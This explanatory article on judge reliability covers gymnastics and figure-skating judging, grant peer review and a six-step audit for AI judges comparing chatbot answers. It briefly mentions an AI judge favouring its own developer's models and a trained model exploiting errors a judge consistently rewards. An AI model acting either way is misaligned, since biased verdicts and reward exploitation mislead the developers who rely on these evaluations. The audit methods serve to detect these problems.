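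Dressage was the exception, in that its judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as the riding got better. Heiniger and Mercier think the judges have different ideas of what makes a performance good. If so, an organizer can't improve dressage judging by removing the judges furthest from the median, because the panel has no shared standard to enforce.

### Catching a judge who is usually accurate

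A monitoring system that flags every large error will mostly catch erratic judges, even honest ones. An accurate judge who occasionally helps a compatriot might never make an error large enough to stand out. Mercier and Heiniger therefore set a separate limit for each judge, at twice the normal error multiplied by the judge's own marking score. If the normal error is 0.2 points, the rule flags a precise judge with a marking score of 0.6 for any error above 0.24 points, and an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 only for errors above 0.6 points. It flags about 5% of marks overall. A flag is a reason to review the video, since the judge may have made an honest mistake or been the only one to get the mark right.

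The federation no longer checks whether judges put gymnasts in the right order. Mercier and Heiniger simulated 1,000 average judges at the men's floor final of the 2016 Olympics and tried several ways of scoring their rankings. Some gave nearly the same information as the marking score. Others penalized good judges whose small errors happened to reverse the order of two medalists.

The system's main advantage is that it uses long records of each judge's marks. In men's gymnastics, the execution part of the federation's theoretical exam for judges uses 30 routines. If errors follow a bell curve, a marking score based on 30 routines is typically off by about 13%, while one based on 1,000 is off by about 2%. Mercier and Heiniger found clear differences even among judges with the highest qualification. They didn't test whether the same judges did better from year to year, but with so many marks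 per judge, luck alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

Seniority was also a poor guide to accuracy in these records. In most disciplines, the federation chose two reference judges for each panel and gave them extra power. If they agreed with each other but differed enough from the ordinary judges, their average counted for half of the execution score. Yet the reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary judges in artistic gymnastics, and no better or even worse in the other disciplines. Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping the additional judges but removing their extra power. Developers who test a judge against a senior expert or a larger AI model should likewise check that the expert or model is more accurate.

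The median has the same weakness as other comparisons with colleagues, because an accurate judge on an inaccurate panel will look bad. After competitions, committees watch the videos and set better control scores, but their members may know the judges' marks and be friends with some of the judges. Reviewers should therefore set their own marks before they see the judges' marks.

### What happened when skating hid its judges' names

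Publishing each judge's marks lets outsiders look for bias, but it also lets people who have made a secret deal with a judge check whether the judge kept it. After the 2002 Olympic scandal, the ISU stopped showing which judge had given which mark, hoping to make vote trading harder.

Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, tested whether this worked. Without names, it was no longer possible to compare a judge's mark with the rest of the panel's, but a skater's average score with a compatriot on the panel could still be compared with the same skater's average without one:

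$$\text{score} = b \times \text{compatriot on panel} + \text{skater's usual standard} + \text{leniency of the round} + \text{error}$$

Here $b$ is the total benefit of having a compatriot judge, including any help from the other judges. The study covered 16 events before the scandal, 23 events with hidden names and the old 6.0 scoring system, and 107 events with hidden names and the new scoring system. The middle group is the most useful because it separates the effect of hiding names from the effect of the new scoring.

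The benefit of having a compatriot judge was about 20% larger when names were hidden, although the increase was not statistically significant. The benefit did not shrink even though panels had grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have made each judge less influential. Under the new scoring system, the benefit was again slightly larger relative to the differences between skaters. It appeared in the subjective marks but not in the base values or the deductions for falls, so skaters probably weren't just performing better when a compatriot was judging.

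This is fairly good evidence that hiding names didn't reduce favoritism, but weak evidence that hiding them increased it. The change came right after a scandal, which may have affected the judges' behavior in other ways. Zitzewitz also couldn't tell whether vote trading had fallen while ordinary national bias had risen.

According to Heiniger and Mercier, the ISU went back to publishing judges' names with their marks after disputed judging at the 2014 Olympics. Public attention may reduce bias in other sports too. They cite research on professional basketball in which referees' racial bias disappeared after a study of it became widely known. But they cite a gymnastics experiment in which judges who could see their colleagues' marks adjusted their own to match. Organizers should therefore publish each judge's marks by name after an event but hide them from the other judges during it.

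Publishing an AI judge's verdicts, along with the model version and the prompt, lets outsiders check whether the judge favors its own developer's models, though it won't in itself make the judge fairer.

### Skating's new oversight of judges in 2026

At the ISU's congress in June 2026, the company Maelstrom presented an analysis of judges' performance data, which the ISU (2026) says will support consistency and transparency. In July, the ISU appointed its first Heads of Officials, Emilie Billow for figure skating and Nathalie Lambert for speed skating. The new roles are meant to strengthen the training, evaluation and performance management of officials. Billow discussed education and accountability for judges in an October interview (Kellar, 2026, *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*).

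It is too early to know whether these steps have improved the judging. They are most likely to help if a judge's record affects later appointments, as Zitzewitz found in ski jumping. That could be hard to arrange in figure skating, where national federations have traditionally picked the judges.

### Giving reviewers feedback

An organizer can tell inconsistent judges how their scores compare with other people's instead of replacing them. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) tested this with 42 reviewers at the Norwegian foundation Dam in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. They randomly assigned 19 reviewers to receive two personal reports and the other 23 to receive one general report about the committee. The personal reports compared each reviewer's average score, spread of scores and level of agreement with those of the whole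 committee. The second personal report came while reviewers could still change their scores.

The researchers compared 2,398 pairs of reviews from before and after the feedback. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with personal reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other group. The difference between these improvements was not statistically significant. With so few reviewers, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the personal reports. It also had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether both kinds of report helped or agreement would have improved anyway.

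The later study of Norwegian funders suggests why the result was disappointing. Removing every reviewer's leniency or strictness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so a report that helps reviewers correct their averages can't achieve much. Reviewers disagreed mostly about particular applications, and the reports gave no guidance on those.

Training on what each score means may do more. Hesselberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an 11-minute video raised agreement from an ICC of 0.61 to 0.89. But the participants only matched written criteria to scores, which is much easier than reviewing proposals.

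### An audit for an AI judge

Developers can test an AI judge much more thoroughly than a human judge, because the AI doesn't get tired or remember earlier items. Suppose a developer wants an AI judge to compare answers from two versions of a chatbot. The developer collects 200 pairs of answers, with about the same share of close comparisons as in real use, and then takes six steps.

1. Send each pair to the judge twice, in separate calls with caching off and the settings planned for real use. Keep the order of the answers the same both times, but put version A first in half of the pairs and version B first in the rest. The share of pairs on which the verdict changes is the flip rate for blind duplicates.
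2. Send each pair again with reworded instructions. Someone who didn't write the new wording should first confirm that it means the same thing.
3. Send each pair again with the original wording and the answers in the opposite order.
4. Send each pair twice more with makers' names attached. One answer carries the name of the judge's own developer and the other a rival's name, and the names change places for the second call. Count how often the verdict follows the name.
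5. Mix in pairs for which the right verdict is known, such as a correct answer and a copy with a planted error. Include the kinds of error that matter most in real use.
6. Have two experts judge the 200 pairs separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI judge's.

Steps 1 to 4 take six calls per pair, or 1,200 in total. The 400 expert verdicts will usually cost far more, so a developer on a tight budget should have experts judge fewer pairs rather than skip any of these steps.

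The flip rate from step 1 is the baseline for steps 2 and 3. If 14% of verdicts change on exact repeats and 22% change when the answers trade places, position accounts for about 8 percentage points. How often the two experts agree with each other indicates how often a good judge should agree with them. If they agree on 80% of pairs, are equally accurate and make independent errors, a perfect judge would agree with each of them 89% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with each expert 80% of the time is then about as accurate as they are. Agreement well above 89% would suggest that the judge shares some of the experts' errors.

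### What 200 duplicates can show

Suppose the verdict changes on 28 of the 200 duplicates, a flip rate of 14%. The margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{200}} = 0.048$$

or about 5 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 19%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,160 duplicates. Even if no verdicts changed in 200 duplicates, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

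Comparisons between steps are less precise. The 8-point effect of position has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, because both flip rates are uncertain. The margin will be somewhat smaller if the same close pairs tend to flip in both tests. A developer who finds no effect of position with 200 pairs has therefore ruled out only a large effect.

The margin also matters when a developer chooses among many judges. If 20 judges all had a true flip rate of 14%, and chance affected each one separately, the best of them would typically appear to have a rate of about 9%. The developer should test the winner again on new pairs before relying on its result.

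### Setting pass marks

The right pass mark depends on what the verdicts will be used for. For a ranking based on thousands of comparisons, a flip rate of 14% may do little harm. If a single verdict goes against the judge's usual choice 8% of the time, a model that is the judge's usual choice in 60% of comparisons will still win about 58%. But a bias of 2 percentage points toward one maker could reverse the order of two closely matched models, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct it. A developer building a ranking can therefore accept a fairly high flip rate but should set a strict limit on bias.

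Random changes in the verdict matter much more if a single verdict decides whether a student passes or an appeal succeeds. The developer might then require a flip rate below 5% and send cases with split verdicts to a person. If the judge is used to train another model, the strictest limit should apply to the known-answer pairs, because the model being trained will learn to exploit any error that the judge consistently rewards.

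Developers should set the pass marks before they see the results and compare them with the whole margin of error. A judge with a measured rate of 14% and a range of 9% to 19% passes a limit of 20% and fails a limit of 5%. For a limit of 15%, the audit is inconclusive, and the developer should add more duplicates and count all of them.

### How the audit compares with an existing protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating AI judges. Developers should report kappa alongside raw agreement, test every pair in both orders, and run at least three repeats at temperature 0 with caching off. They should use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If repeatability is above 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

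The protocol is easier to carry out than the six-step audit because it uses benchmarks that already have labels. It also requires kappa and two kinds of benchmark, which are useful additions to the audit, especially since judges that did well on preferences sometimes did badly on facts. But it doesn't test the effects of rewording or makers' names, and it doesn't include a second human rating to show how reliable the labels are. Its repeats at temperature 0 will also miss much of a judge's uncertainty.

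DeepSeek V3.2 would pass the limit of 0.10 for position bias with a score of 0.094, which means its choices were 9 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. That may be acceptable if the developer always has the judge compare each pair in both orders and averages the results. But if the judge sees each pair only once and the same model always comes first, a bias that large could decide the ranking.

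### When to repeat the audit

An audit of an AI judge can remain valid for longer than a wine judge's test result, because a person's consistency may change from year to year, while a fixed model with a fixed prompt keeps behaving the same way. Developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the model, the prompt or the settings, or start judging a different kind of item.

The model can also change without the developer's knowledge. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, and describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in 2026. Developers can watch for such changes by regularly sending the judge items with stored verdicts, as English exam boards do to monitor their examiners.

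For example, a developer could send the 200 pairs to the judge once a month and count how many verdicts differ from those in the original audit. With a flip rate of 14%, about 28 will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.14 \times 0.86} = 4.9$$

An alarm set at 43 changed verdicts, about three standard deviations above 28, would rarely go off by chance. If an update raised the expected share of changed verdicts to 25%, the alarm would detect it in the first month about 89% of the time. The developer should keep these pairs private so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

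An alarm shows that the judge has changed, but the new verdicts may be better than the old ones. The known-answer pairs and the experts' verdicts can show whether they are better or worse. Scores from before and after the change shouldn't appear in the same ranking until the developer has repeated the audit.
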